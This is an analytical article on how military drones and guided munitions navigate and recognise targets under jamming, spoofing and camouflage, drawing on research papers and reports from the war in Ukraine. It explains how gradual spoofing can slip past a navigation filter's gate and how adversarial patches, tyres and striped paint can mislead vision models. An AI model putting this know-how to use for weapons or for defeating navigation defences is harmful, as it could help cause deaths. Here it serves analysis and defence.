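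The attackers had a lot of help in both demonstrations. The drone was hovering, and the yacht's owner let the team transmit from on board. Both vehicles also relied on open civil signals, whereas military receivers can use encrypted ones. The tests showed that spoofing could steer ordinary commercial equipment of the time, but they don't give a success rate against a fast weapon. They also could not settle Iran's claim that it captured an American surveillance drone by spoofing in December 2011.

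### Why inertial sensors buy only a little time

Inertial sensors are the obvious backup when the satellite position disappears or looks wrong, because false radio signals don't affect them. But their errors add up, and a constant accelerometer error *b* becomes a position error of *bt*²/2 after *t* seconds. The accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the earlier example therefore causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

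Position errors caused by gyroscopes grow even faster. If a gyroscope registers a slow rotation that isn't happening, the calculated vertical gradually tilts, and the computer counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration. A constant rotation error ω then causes a position error of about *g*ω*t*³/6, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At one degree per hour, the position error is 1.7 metres after one minute and 1,700 metres after ten. Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS*, a policy paper on backups for American weapons, describes inertial errors as growing quadratically or cubically.

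This matters more the longer the gap lasts. A drone flying at 40 metres per second crosses a two-kilometre jammed zone in 50 seconds, and the accelerometer error above would put it off by 12.5 metres. In a 20-kilometre zone, the same error would put it off by 1,250 metres. Better sensors lengthen the usable time, but the error still grows, and the sensors are heavier and more expensive.

### How a filter accepts or rejects a position

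A navigation filter repeats the same steps many times a minute. It predicts the current position from the last one and the inertial measurements. When a satellite position arrives, it calculates the difference from the prediction and compares this with the difference that ordinary errors would cause. If the two are compatible, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the new position:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

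*K* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction.

The compatibility check is called a gate. Suppose that ordinary errors in the prediction and the measurement together have a standard deviation σ of 5 metres on each of two axes, east and north. The filter calculates

*D*² = (Δ*x*² + Δ*y*²) / σ²,

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the differences on the two axes. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, *D*² exceeds 9.21 only once in 100 times without interference. A filter that rejects anything above 9.21 therefore rejects jumps of more than 5 × √9.21, or about 15 metres. It also throws away one good position in 100, which rarely matters.

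This works well against a spoofer who suddenly moves the drone's apparent position by a kilometre. It works badly against gradual errors, such as the yacht's slow drift, because the filter compares each new position with a prediction that earlier false positions have already shifted. If each accepted position moves the estimate by three metres, it is 300 metres off after 100 positions, even if no single difference comes near 15 metres.

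A filter can detect a smaller steady pull by averaging many differences, because ordinary errors scatter in all directions and largely cancel out, leaving the pull. The average of 25 independent differences has a standard deviation of 5/√25 = 1 metre, so the same 99 per cent test would flag an average difference of about three metres.

Inertial sensors limit how far a false signal can pull the position estimate undetected. But many filters also estimate the errors of their own sensors, and a slow pull looks the same as a faulty accelerometer. If the false position drifts by 18 metres in the first minute, the filter may attribute the drift to an accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared and wrongly compensate for it. The filter's gate, which rejects large jumps in position, also widens after an outage because the predicted position is less certain. With a σ of 20 metres, it accepts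 jumps of up to 61 metres. A drone that has just left a jammed zone is therefore less able to detect a false signal.

### Catching a false satellite signal

*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from China's National University of Defense Technology, explains why satellite navigation is so vulnerable. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and can arrive at only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, well below the receiver's thermal noise. The format of the civil signals is also public, so a receiver cannot easily tell a real signal from a false one in the same format. The survey describes jamming as adding random errors and spoofing as adding a systematic one. A filter can average out random errors, but a systematic error will shift its output.

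The countermeasures in the survey fall into signal processing, antenna arrays and machine learning. Signal processing can check for unusual signal strength or for two versions of the same satellite's signal. An antenna array can measure where signals come from, which helps identify a single spoofer because all its signals come from one direction, while real satellites are spread across the sky. A machine-learning detector learns to separate real from false signals using recorded examples, so it may not recognize a spoofer unlike those in the recordings.

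Zeng and colleagues point out that drones often can't carry large arrays or run complex algorithms, and they still list the lack of countermeasures designed for drones as an open problem. Results from a heavy laboratory receiver may therefore be a poor guide to how a cheap attack drone would perform.

Authentication makes signals with a public format harder to forge by adding a secret code or digital signature that a forger cannot produce without the key. The US military encrypts some GPS signals for its own receivers, and Europe's Galileo system signs its navigation data for civil users. An attacker without the key can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them. A receiver that accepted the copies would calculate the position of the antenna that recorded them. The copies arrive late, so a good onboard clock can expose them. Authentication does not protect against jamming, which is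 one reason guided shells with military receivers can still miss.

Comparing GPS with an independent position is the most general check, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker made the false signal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, used a car's camera to find its place in the lane and compared this with a detailed map and the GPS position. When the positions differed, their software detected the attack and combined other sources to correct the error. They tested this in a simulator and on recorded data. A drone has no lane markings, but it could compare GPS with a position from map matching.

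Such a check also catches gradual errors, provided the second position does not drift. Suppose the satellite and map positions each have a standard deviation of 5 metres per axis. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 metres, and the 99 per cent gate lies at 21 metres. The check will normally detect a false satellite position soon after its error passes that distance, however slowly the error grew. But it shows only that the two positions disagree. Choosing between them requires further evidence, such as a spoofing alarm from the receiver or a third sensor.

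### Flying by camera and satellite picture

Tests without an adversary show how accurate that second position can be. *NGPS* (Sharma, 2026) reports five flights of 6 to 12 minutes each by a six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera. Once or twice a second, a learned matcher compared the camera view with Google Earth images. Between matches, the drone relied on visual-inertial odometry, which combines visual odometry with inertial sensors.

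Odometry alone had a root-mean-square error of 10.37 metres, and adding the satellite pictures cut this to 2.94 metres. (This measure gives large errors extra weight.) Over farmland, where repetitive fields offer few distinctive points, the error fell from 15.32 metres to 2.73. For short flights in good visibility, Sharma's results are a fairly strong counterexample to the claim by Zeng and colleagues that satellite navigation is the only viable source of precise absolute positions over extended periods.

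However, the drone flew at only 2 to 4 metres per second, far slower than an attack drone. Even these speeds caused some matches to fail, because the software searched only a small square of the satellite picture to save computing time. At 4 metres per second, matching succeeded 64 per cent of the time when the software centred the square on the last known position, and 85 per cent when it moved the square ahead using the estimated speed. Height also affected the results. At 150 metres, matching failed for 22 per cent of frames, and the error was 6.04 metres.

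In these tests, a very low threshold for accepting matched points let in bad matches, which raised the error to 3.74 metres even though matching succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A very high threshold cut the success rate to 63 per cent and raised the error to 4.87 metres, because the drone spent longer on odometry alone. Giving poor matches less weight worked better than rejecting them. Rejection slightly reduced the typical error but raised the largest error from 7.82 to 8.14 metres, while weighting reduced the largest error to 6.87 metres. The weights depend on how well the pictures match, so a false position would still get a lot of weight if the pictures appeared to match well.

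Sharma's figures may not hold for a drone whose camera looks ahead at a slant. Even with the camera pointing down, the drone must fly higher than about 40 metres for its view to resemble a satellite picture closely enough. *SatFix* (2026) estimates a drone's position and heading from a satellite map and one or a few pictures taken at a slant.

### Rain, snow, water and old maps

The strongest evidence on bad visibility comes from digitally altered pictures. In *ReLATE*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) added 27 kinds of damage to drone pictures, each at three strengths, and tested whether models trained on clean pictures could find the matching satellite picture. On the larger of the two test collections, their model ranked the right picture first 95 per cent of the time with clean drone pictures, 88 per cent with mild damage, 71 per cent with moderate damage and 50 per cent with severe damage.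 The best earlier model reached 45 per cent with severe damage.

| Condition, averaged over three strengths | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|
| Night | 91% |
| Fog | 88% |
| Snow | 66% |
| Rain | 61% |
| Fog, rain and snow together | 36% |

The figure for night looks optimistic, because darkening a daylight picture keeps the daytime shadows and probably more detail than a small camera would record at night. Smoke isn't among the 27 kinds. Fog is the closest, but it usually covers the whole picture, whereas smoke can hide one landmark completely and leave the rest clear. An army can also make smoke when and where it wants.

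*VISTA* (2025) used cameras pointing straight down to record the same route at different times of year, as the seasons changed the ground. All the older methods performed significantly worse when comparing the seasons that looked most different. They also discarded the parts of the route over water, where there was nothing to match. A published error that excludes such stretches covers only the parts of a flight where the method works.

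*One year in a forest* (2026) offers a good design for this kind of test. The researchers made maps in June, October and January, then tried to navigate with each one in August, November and March without updating it. They also tested each map on the recording it was made from, which separates the effect of the season from ordinary faults in the method. Even a method that otherwise coped well had an error above 2 per cent in two of the winter cases.

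Outdated satellite pictures cause the same trouble, and Sharma lists them as a limitation. Near a front, shelling can destroy the buildings and tree lines that a matcher relies on. An attacker can take newer pictures, but satellites can't photograph the ground through cloud, and the places with the heaviest fighting change fastest.

### Attacks on visual navigation

Researchers have attacked both visual odometry and map matching. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) simulated a drone flying towards a building with a pattern 30 metres high and 30 wide on its wall. They computed the pattern to make a learned odometry model's errors accumulate, then tested it on routes they had not used to compute it. They also used software to insert a smaller pattern into real footage from an indoor drone. Finally, they ran a closed-loop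 simulation, in which the odometry steered the drone.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked a program that maps a room while tracking the camera's position in it. They altered the camera pictures digitally. They had no inside knowledge of the program's learned part, so they computed the changes using an ordinary image classifier.

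The closest evidence on map matching comes from road navigation. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) studied programs that compare a camera picture with stored pictures and adopt the location of the most similar one. They used inside knowledge of one model to digitally alter 3,876 pictures taken from a car, then tested the altered pictures on that model and three others.

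| Experiment | Average error without attack | Average error with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nemcovsky and colleagues, simulated flights of 10 m | 2.6 m | 6.1 m |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues, real footage, flights of 1.56 m | 0.23 m | 0.30 m |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues, closed loop, flights of 45 m | 28.5 m | 32 m |
| Gkeka and colleagues, one route through a room | 0.16 m | 0.63 m |
| Malone and colleagues, model used to compute the attack | 2.86 m | 353.5 m |
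| Malone and colleagues, least affected other model | 1.80 m | 2.43 m |

(The metres for Nemcovsky and colleagues follow from the percentages of distance flown that they report.)

The closed-loop result offers little reassurance. The pattern increased the error by only 12 per cent, but without it the drone was already 28.5 metres off after flying 45 metres. An attack can do little to worsen navigation this poor, and no designer would rely on it alone to guide a weapon. The simulated 10-metre flights are better evidence that the pattern works, since random patterns of the same size slightly reduced the error. However, the pattern had to fill 22 per cent of the image on average. When shrunk to 18.75 metres a side, still larger than most advertising boards, it raised the error by only 20 per cent. In the real footage, the difference was about seven centimetres.

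Gkeka and colleagues' results depended heavily on the route. A fairly weak attack made the program lose track of the camera in 76 per cent of frames on one route. On another, around a desk with many objects on it, the program never lost track, even under the strongest attack. The researchers found that scenes showing mostly bare floor were more vulnerable, and featureless ground seems to make both ordinary failures and attacks worse.

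Malone and colleagues' mean error of 353.5 metres is the most alarming number in the table and needs the most careful reading. The median error under the same attack was 8 metres, meaning half the pictures still gave a position at least that accurate, and very large errors among the others drove up the mean. For the model in the last row, the mean error barely changed, but the share of pictures it placed within three metres fell from 85 to 68 per cent. A mean error alone can therefore make an attack look far worse or far milder than it would be for a particular drone.

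These were single positions, estimated without a filter. A gate catches jumps of several hundred metres, so a drone that checked each match against its prediction would reject most of the worst matches. An attack on odometry is more like the yacht case, because the error grows a little with each frame and shifts the prediction itself. Map matching can correct that error, as it did in Sharma's flights, but only while the error is within the gate. Beyond that, the filter will reject the correct map position as a jump. Designers need a rule for recovering from this, such as widening the search when several rejected matches agree with one another.

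Malone and colleagues also tested cruder changes to the data. Random noise had little effect, but values copied from the stored reference pictures caused large errors. To insert those values, an attacker would have to read the drone's stored maps and alter data inside its computer, and someone with that much access could sabotage the drone more simply. The risk is still a reason to encrypt the maps, which the makers of the Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia investigation had not done.

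In a further experiment, a simulated robot made attacks less likely by changing its speed when a detector raised too many alarms. A detector that caught 75 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 25 per cent of clean pictures roughly halved the mean error but hardly changed the largest error. The experiment simulated the detector as a random process with those rates, so it shows how good a detector would need to be, but a working one still has to be built.

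Conventional odometry programs, which don't use learned models, can also be misled. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori misled one in simulation with a patch whose contents moved steadily in one direction. Such a program can register movement in the scene as movement of the camera. In an older simulation, from *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks* (2022), a patch in a city scene kept a self-driving car from reaching its destination. None of these experiments put a physical pattern in front of a flying drone that also had inertial sensors and a map, so it is unknown how well one would work against such a drone.

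### Is visual navigation "unjammable"?

Sellers of drones with visual navigation often call them unjammable, and Helsing's "immune" is a version of the same claim. The claim is true in a narrow sense, because a radio transmitter cannot jam a camera and a drone that never uses satellite signals cannot follow false ones. This is an advantage, since one jammer can affect every satellite receiver over a wide area, while smoke or a painted pattern works only where someone has put it.

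But the drone now has to see the ground, and the ground has to be distinctive and still match the map. The Belfer Center says visual matching fails in cloud, when the light changes dramatically, and when the seasons change. Since these occur naturally, an enemy may only need to jam the satellite signal and wait for low cloud.

Average success rates don't show this risk because failures come in clusters. Matching failed 13 per cent of the time in Sharma's flights. If those failures were scattered at random, the drone would rarely go more than a few seconds without a position, and the accelerometer error described earlier would add only half a metre in ten seconds. During ten minutes above unbroken cloud, the same error would add 1,800 metres. A buyer therefore needs to know the longest gap between good positions, and the weather in which it occurred, as well as the average error.

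The Belfer Center proposes that a weapon navigate by camera when it can, then by the shape of the terrain, then by small variations in the Earth's magnetic field, and by inertial sensors when everything else fails. Its paper illustrates this with a browser simulation of a 25-kilometre flight across an atoll in the South China Sea under full cloud. The camera provided none of the 44 positions, terrain matching provided 31, magnetic matching ten and the inertial sensors three. The median error was 21 metres.

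The principle is sound, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. The program gives terrain matching a preset success rate of about 78 per cent, so its result of 31 positions out of 44 mostly reproduces that assumption. An atoll is also mostly flat ground and water, where terrain matching is likely to do poorly, according to the paper. The simulation leaves out spoofing and other enemy action.

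Combining several navigation methods also protects a weapon only to the extent that they fail independently. Sharma's software searches a square of the satellite image about 90 metres wide, centred on the expected position, and Sharma notes that this limits recovery from large position errors. If a weapon took the expected position from a spoofed satellite receiver, the software might search the wrong part of the image even when the camera had a clear view of the ground.

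## Combat reports of jammed navigation and deceived target recognition

The war in Ukraine has produced many reports of weapons that went off course or headed for the wrong object. The best-documented reports concern satellite-guided shells and bombs, which were jammed in large numbers but contain no learned model. Reports of deceived target recognition are newer and less well supported. Most consist of photographs of something Russian troops have painted or built, plus a guess about its purpose.

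### From 70 per cent to 6

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, with inertial sensors as a backup. Its effectiveness in Ukraine is often said to have fallen from 70 per cent to 6 per cent. Daniel Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave these figures to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in March 2024. In his written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), he wrote that the fall took six weeks. At the hearing, he said it took "a matter of a few months", according to the transcript, *Too Critical to Fail* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024). He also gave two figures for how long a Ukrainian radio lasts before it needs reprogramming (three months in writing, three weeks aloud), so his time spans are rough at best.

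A footnote in the written testimony credits the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Watling's own account, *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025), came out the following January. Watling and Sylvia give the same 70 and 6 per cent but do not mention six weeks. They date the low point to August 2023 and blame Russian electronic warfare. They attribute the early misses largely to people who reported the wrong coordinates when calling for fire.

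In May 2024, The Washington Post and The New York Times described confidential Ukrainian assessments of the same shells. The Washington Post obtained its documents directly, and the Sun Journal republished its story. The New York Times saw one report and had another described to it, according to the version of its story in The Japan Times (2024). Kyiv Post summarises the New York Times figures, which cover nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023.

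| Account | Hit rate at first | Hit rate later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| Patt, aloud | 70% | 6% | "A few months" |
| Watling and Sylvia | 70% | 6% | First use in Ukraine to August 2023 |
| New York Times, via Kyiv Post | 55% | 6% | January to August 2023 |
| Washington Post, via Sun Journal | Over 50% | Under 10% | Several months of 2023 |

The fall must have taken longer than six weeks, because the Ukrainian count starts in December 2022 and the low point came at least eight months later. The six-week figure may describe the steepest part of the fall. The Economist's *Electronic warfare* (2023) reports that something changed in March 2023, after which weeks went by without a successful hit. None of these accounts gives the monthly figures needed to settle how long the fall took.

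The many sources that give the 6 per cent figure may not be independent. Watling has interviewed Ukrainian commanders and the newspapers read Ukrainian documents, so they may all be repeating one count. The starting figure is even less certain. The sources give 70 and 55 per cent, which could be the rates for 2022 and January 2023 respectively, or could reflect different definitions of a hit.

The later figure also rests on less data. The assessment relied on people seeing where shells landed, and it warned that Ukraine fired far fewer towards the end and that many went unobserved. Suppose gunners fired 100 shells in August, observers saw 50 land, and 3 of those hit. The observed hit rate would be 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 17. If the 50 unseen shells had hit as often as those fired in January, the true rate would be about 30 per cent. That would still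 be a large fall, so the missing observations cast doubt on the exact figure but not on the decline.

The reported costs don't fully match the reported hit rates. According to Kyiv Post, the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, and in the worst case one shell in 19 hit. At $100,000 a shell, roughly the top price in Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says*, a cost of $1.9 million matches one hit in 19 exactly. But $300,000 implies one hit in three, not 55 per cent, so those two figures were calculated differently.

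### Was it only the jamming?

Kyiv Post suggests other possible causes. Excalibur needs time-consuming programming before each shot, and crews in a hurry may have skipped steps. The target's coordinates may have been wrong, or its height, which drone crews often have to estimate. The Washington Post reports that guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and that nobody could say why. GPS jamming doesn't explain the decline in shells that don't use GPS, so something else must have been going wrong, at least for those shells.

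In February 2023 Ukraine began using the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, and its success rate dropped within weeks. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May, Russian forces added countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached a low in July. It was still above 60 per cent for much of the year. Excalibur got no comparable fix before Washington stopped supplying it, so the two records differ partly in how the supplier responded.

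According to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a JDAM should land within 5 metres of its target with GPS, and within 30 metres with inertial sensors alone. In Ukraine, jammed bombs missed by anything from 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. Losing GPS could explain the short misses, but not the long ones.

One possibility is that the bomb gets an inaccurate position from the aircraft before release. The 30-metre figure assumes an accurate one and a flight of up to 100 seconds. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Defense One that Ukraine's Soviet-built aircraft can't provide an accurate position. Ukraine also uses a winged version that can glide for 80 kilometres, which leaves more time for inertial drift. The other possibility is spoofing, which Clark, citing a presentation by Ukrainian soldiers, says the Russians use. The difference matters to designers because better inertial sensors would help with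 the first problem but do little about spoofing if the bomb still relied on its satellite position.

The GBU-39, a small American glide bomb, did much better, with nearly 90 per cent of those dropped from aircraft hitting their targets. The Ukrainian documents attribute this to its small surface area, which makes it harder to detect and intercept but doesn't explain why jamming affects it less. The same bomb failed when launched from the ground on a rocket. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, blamed jamming, along with tactical and logistical problems, for the failure of an adapted weapon. He didn't name the weapon, but experts identified it as the ground-launched GBU-39. The air-dropped bomb's results were therefore a poor guide to how the ground-launched version would perform.

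Words like "ineffective" are harder to use than any of these numbers. A senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had become "completely ineffective". But according to the same article, Kyiv still considered the launcher's rockets effective, although jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. Both statements can be true, because a 15-metre miss matters much less against an ammunition depot than against a pontoon bridge.

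### A jammed receiver is not a deceived model

The Excalibur shell has no learned model to deceive, so its figures are not direct evidence about attacks on AI. An article that cites them as a failure of "smart" or "AI-enabled" weapons confuses the shell's failures with failures of AI.

Reports of jammed navigation still matter here, partly because many AI-guided drones carry a satellite receiver. If the receiver gives a false position, the drone may search the wrong area even if its recognition model works well. Ukrainian officials said Storm Shadow missiles were less affected by jamming because they have two other means of navigation, one of which matches the terrain to a stored map. Russian air defences still shot some down.

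Excalibur went from good to nearly useless although nobody changed the shell. A test before its delivery could have been accurate and still have misled the buyer by the following summer, so a hit rate is of almost no use without a date. According to Patt's written testimony, a new weapon in Ukraine has about two weeks of peak efficiency before countermeasures emerge. The JDAM's record contradicts a simple two-week peak, so that figure surely doesn't apply to every weapon.

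The evidence on the shells is also a standard for judging other reports, because Ukrainian researchers had a count of rounds fired, observers watching for hits, and results over several months. No comparable public count exists for any of the attempts to deceive target recognition described next.

### Tyres on bombers

A satellite picture from 28 August 2023, before Operation Spiderweb, shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Other pictures show the same on Tu-160 bombers. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, the tyres were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare seeker images with stored ones than to shield the aircraft from drones. Some observers had at first assumed they were physical protection. Ukraine had recently received missiles with infrared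 seekers of the image-matching type.

The US military confirmation mentioned in the headline comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East. At a public discussion in 2024, Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

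Moore was talking about computer vision models in general, and was probably in a position to know of tests. Moore named no model, gave no error rate and didn't mention a missile that had missed. Moore also didn't explain, in the words quoted, how they knew what the Russians intended. A missile that matches stored images may not use a learned model at all, so tyres could fool one kind of seeker and not the other.

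The effect of the tyres on a recognition model would be easy to check. Commercial satellite pictures show the same types of bomber with and without tyres, often on the same airfield, and a developer could run a model on both in an afternoon. The effect on a missile's final approach is much harder to establish because it would require pictures taken by the missile's seeker during a strike.

Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft on the tarmac at Engels-2. If these work, they lead to false detections rather than missed targets.

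### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army trucks with white patterns over their green paint. The War Zone identified two types of truck and at least two designs, one with fairly straight zebra stripes and one with swirling leaf-like shapes. Both designs covered nearly the whole truck, including the wheels.

The purpose of the paint is only slightly better documented than that of the tyres. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report carried by Modern Ghana, cites a photo caption that called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. The caption came from a Russian military blogger, not the unit that painted the truck. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

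Todd Humphreys, who led the drone and yacht spoofing tests, gives a plausible explanation in the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). He says a striped truck no longer resembles the pictures a model learned from. The stripes don't have to be computed for this to work. Even random patches made a detector much worse in some of the software tests described earlier.

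That laboratory page says experts "confirm" that the stripes can throw off optical systems, but Humphreys' explanation isn't a test. In the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's later *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), Humphreys says only that a model "may not realize" what it is looking at. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes an expert who says the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one. White paint that doesn't hide the engine's heat would do little against a drone that uses both.

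None of these sources reports a drone missing a truck because of its stripes, or hitting one despite them. A picture of a burnt-out striped truck would disprove only the claim that the paint always works, which nobody has made.

Stripes may even make some attacks easier. A green truck with white stripes stands out to a human pilot, and a basic tracker needs contrast to stay on the target the pilot selected. The paint makes the most sense against drones that search for targets by themselves. It makes the least sense against drones whose pilots pick the target, which are still the majority in this war.

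### Mannequins and a dummy launcher

The mannequins appeared in the news on 9 November 2026. УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026), from a Ukrainian news agency, reports that Russian troops were setting up false firing positions with dummy soldiers in occupied territory, to distract Ukrainian drones with machine vision. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, for the Polish broadcaster TVP, uses an image from a Telegram channel and gives the danger as wasted ammunition. (The summary has "Russian AI systems" making the mistake, presumably a slip for Ukrainian ones.)

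A photograph can show only the dummies themselves. Armies used similar decoys in the Second World War, long before machine vision was used in combat, and a mannequin could just as well be meant to fool a tired person watching blurry video. But there is no obvious reason why a model trained to find people in uniform would reject a uniformed mannequin, whereas a person might notice that it hasn't moved since the day before.

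The next case is better documented but does not involve AI. *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* (Defense Express, 2 December 2026) presents footage from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade of a dummy weapon launcher. The brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, explained that when Ukrainian drone operators look for the source of Russian artillery fire, they may first find a dummy in plain view, while the real weapon is hidden nearby. In another case, Russian troops had made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank was in a separate shelter with much better camouflage.

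Here, where the objects stood shows their purpose, and they were meant to deceive people. The deception eventually failed in at least this one case, because the brigade found the dummy and published video of it. Falin doesn't say how long the dummy worked or whether anyone fired at it before it was found. The brigade's videos can only include dummies it has recognized, so they leave out any that still fool it.

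### Paint, retrain, repaint

In *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Chapple reports that AI specialists broadly agree a vivid pattern won't protect a truck for long. Humphreys explains that once developers have retrained the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, it will learn that trucks can have stripes. The stripes might even help it identify military trucks, since few civilian vehicles have them.

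However, the enemy can repaint. Moore made this point two years earlier about tyres placed on aircraft. If an army takes six months to retrain its model, the adversary can put something else on top of the aircraft the next day, and the work is wasted. Moore proposed letting the soldiers who notice a change label new pictures themselves and send them off for retraining, without needing their own AI development team.

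So who wins? It depends mainly on two lengths of time. Let *r* be the days from a new pattern's first appearance to updated software on the drones, and *c* the days between one new pattern and the next. If every new pattern works until the update arrives, the share of time for which the model is out of date is

*r*/*c*, or all of the time if *r* is longer than *c*.

If each update takes 14 days and a new pattern appears every 60, the model is out of date 23 per cent of the time. If an update takes Moore's six months, the model never catches up. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because many patterns won't work, and a pattern the model has already learned won't work again. A model trained on ten strange paint schemes may also rely less on paint and more on shape, though nobody has shown this for the models in use.

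Repainting every truck takes much more work than sending out one file. But the developer first has to notice the new pattern, which may be the slowest step here too, and then collect pictures of it, which is hard while few trucks have stripes. Developers could add stripes to old pictures with software, but they would then face the gap between digital and physical patterns seen in the outdoor trials.

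Patt testified that Ukrainian units with their own programmers reach about 50 per cent "efficiency" with their drones, while those that rely on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20. Patt doesn't define efficiency, and a unit good enough to have its own programmers probably has good pilots too, so the whole 30-point gap can't be attributed to quick software changes. The comparison is still one of the few attempts to quantify the value of adapting quickly.

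Training a model to reject decoys is harder than training it to recognize vehicles painted with stripes. A striped truck is still correctly labeled a truck, but to reject a good dummy, the model needs a difference that its sensor can detect. If camera images show no difference, more examples won't help, though heat, movement or a view from another angle might reveal one.

### How AI-guided drones have done under jamming

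The same cycle produced these drones, since jamming led developers to put terminal guidance on board. In 2024, Breaking Defense, an American news site, found that AI-assisted drones had made no measurable difference for either side after more than four months at the front. It also cited an analysis suggesting that Russia had switched off the AI guidance on its Lancet drones. Breaking Defense (2025) later reported that working versions had been appearing on the Ukrainian side since the autumn. By 2026, the website Trench Art was reporting that AI guidance had "largely solved" the jamming problem for Ukrainian drone units.

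In July 2024 a Ukrainian official predicted that AI-operated first-person-view drones could reach hit rates of around 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Most units then had hit rates of 30 to 50 per cent, and new pilots' rates were as low as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. By March 2025, developers were claiming to have achieved 80 per cent, and CSIS gives a similar figure of 70 to 80 per cent. The prediction seems to have turned into a reported result, but none of these sources describes a trial that tested it.

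The commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, who goes by "Michael", had tried the technology and disputed the claim. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, quotes Michael calling a couple of tests "quite inconclusive". Michael said the drone could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, and that a skilled pilot with a good technical setup could reach 80 per cent without AI. A couple of tests by one unit is very little evidence, and software from early 2025 is now old. But Michael had no product to sell, and described a specific failure that a developer can test for.

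Requiring a target to stand out is a serious restriction, because ordinary camouflage exists to prevent that. If current drones still have this limitation, a muddy net may protect a truck better than stripes would.

Reports of individual successes are easier to find. The 20-kilometre strike that a pilot described to Pavlov and Hunder is good evidence that AI guidance can work under jamming, but it doesn't show how often it does. The same is true of strikes by the Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone with partial AI guidance. For *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, published by Modern Ghana, France 24 studied 13 videos of Hornet strikes and found that nine took place more than 80 kilometres behind the front. The videos show how far the drone can reach, but Ukrainian units chose which ones to post. Thirteen successes could come from 15 flights, a success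 rate of 87 per cent, or from 150 flights, a rate of 9 per cent.

For long-range strikes, at least, one estimate includes the failures. RUSI researchers found that only about 10 per cent of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025). Militarnyi reports the figure less clearly. Its headline, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, could mean 10 per cent of the drones that had already got through air defences, which would be a far worse result.

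The estimate covers deep strikes in general, not AI-guided ones specifically, and air defence is a main cause of the losses. It shows how the manufacturer's 80 per cent, counted among drones that reach the target area, and the army's 10 per cent, counted among all drones launched, can both be true. If 100 drones take off, 12 or 13 survive to reach the target area, and 80 per cent of those hit, there are about 10 hits. In this example, better target recognition would add at most two or three more.

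### What doesn't get filmed

To find out whether stripes protect trucks, analysts would have to compare striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, and know how many of each drove past a drone. If drones attacked 20 of each and destroyed 8 plain trucks but only 4 striped ones, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur about 30 per cent of the time even if the paint had no effect. An army would need a few hundred observed encounters to be reasonably sure, and no published source has data on close to even 20 of each.

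The missing cases also aren't missing at random. Drones produce good video of striped trucks that burn but none of those they fail to recognise, so the paint would look useless in drone footage alone even if it worked most of the time. Russian footage has the opposite bias, because a crew that survived can credit its stripes for an escape that had another cause.

Official silence is also weak evidence of whether the stripes work. Ukraine has good reason not to admit that they are defeating its drones, but if they aren't, it has good reason to stay quiet and let the Russians go on painting. Russia's interests are opposite, but it too has good reason to say nothing in either case.

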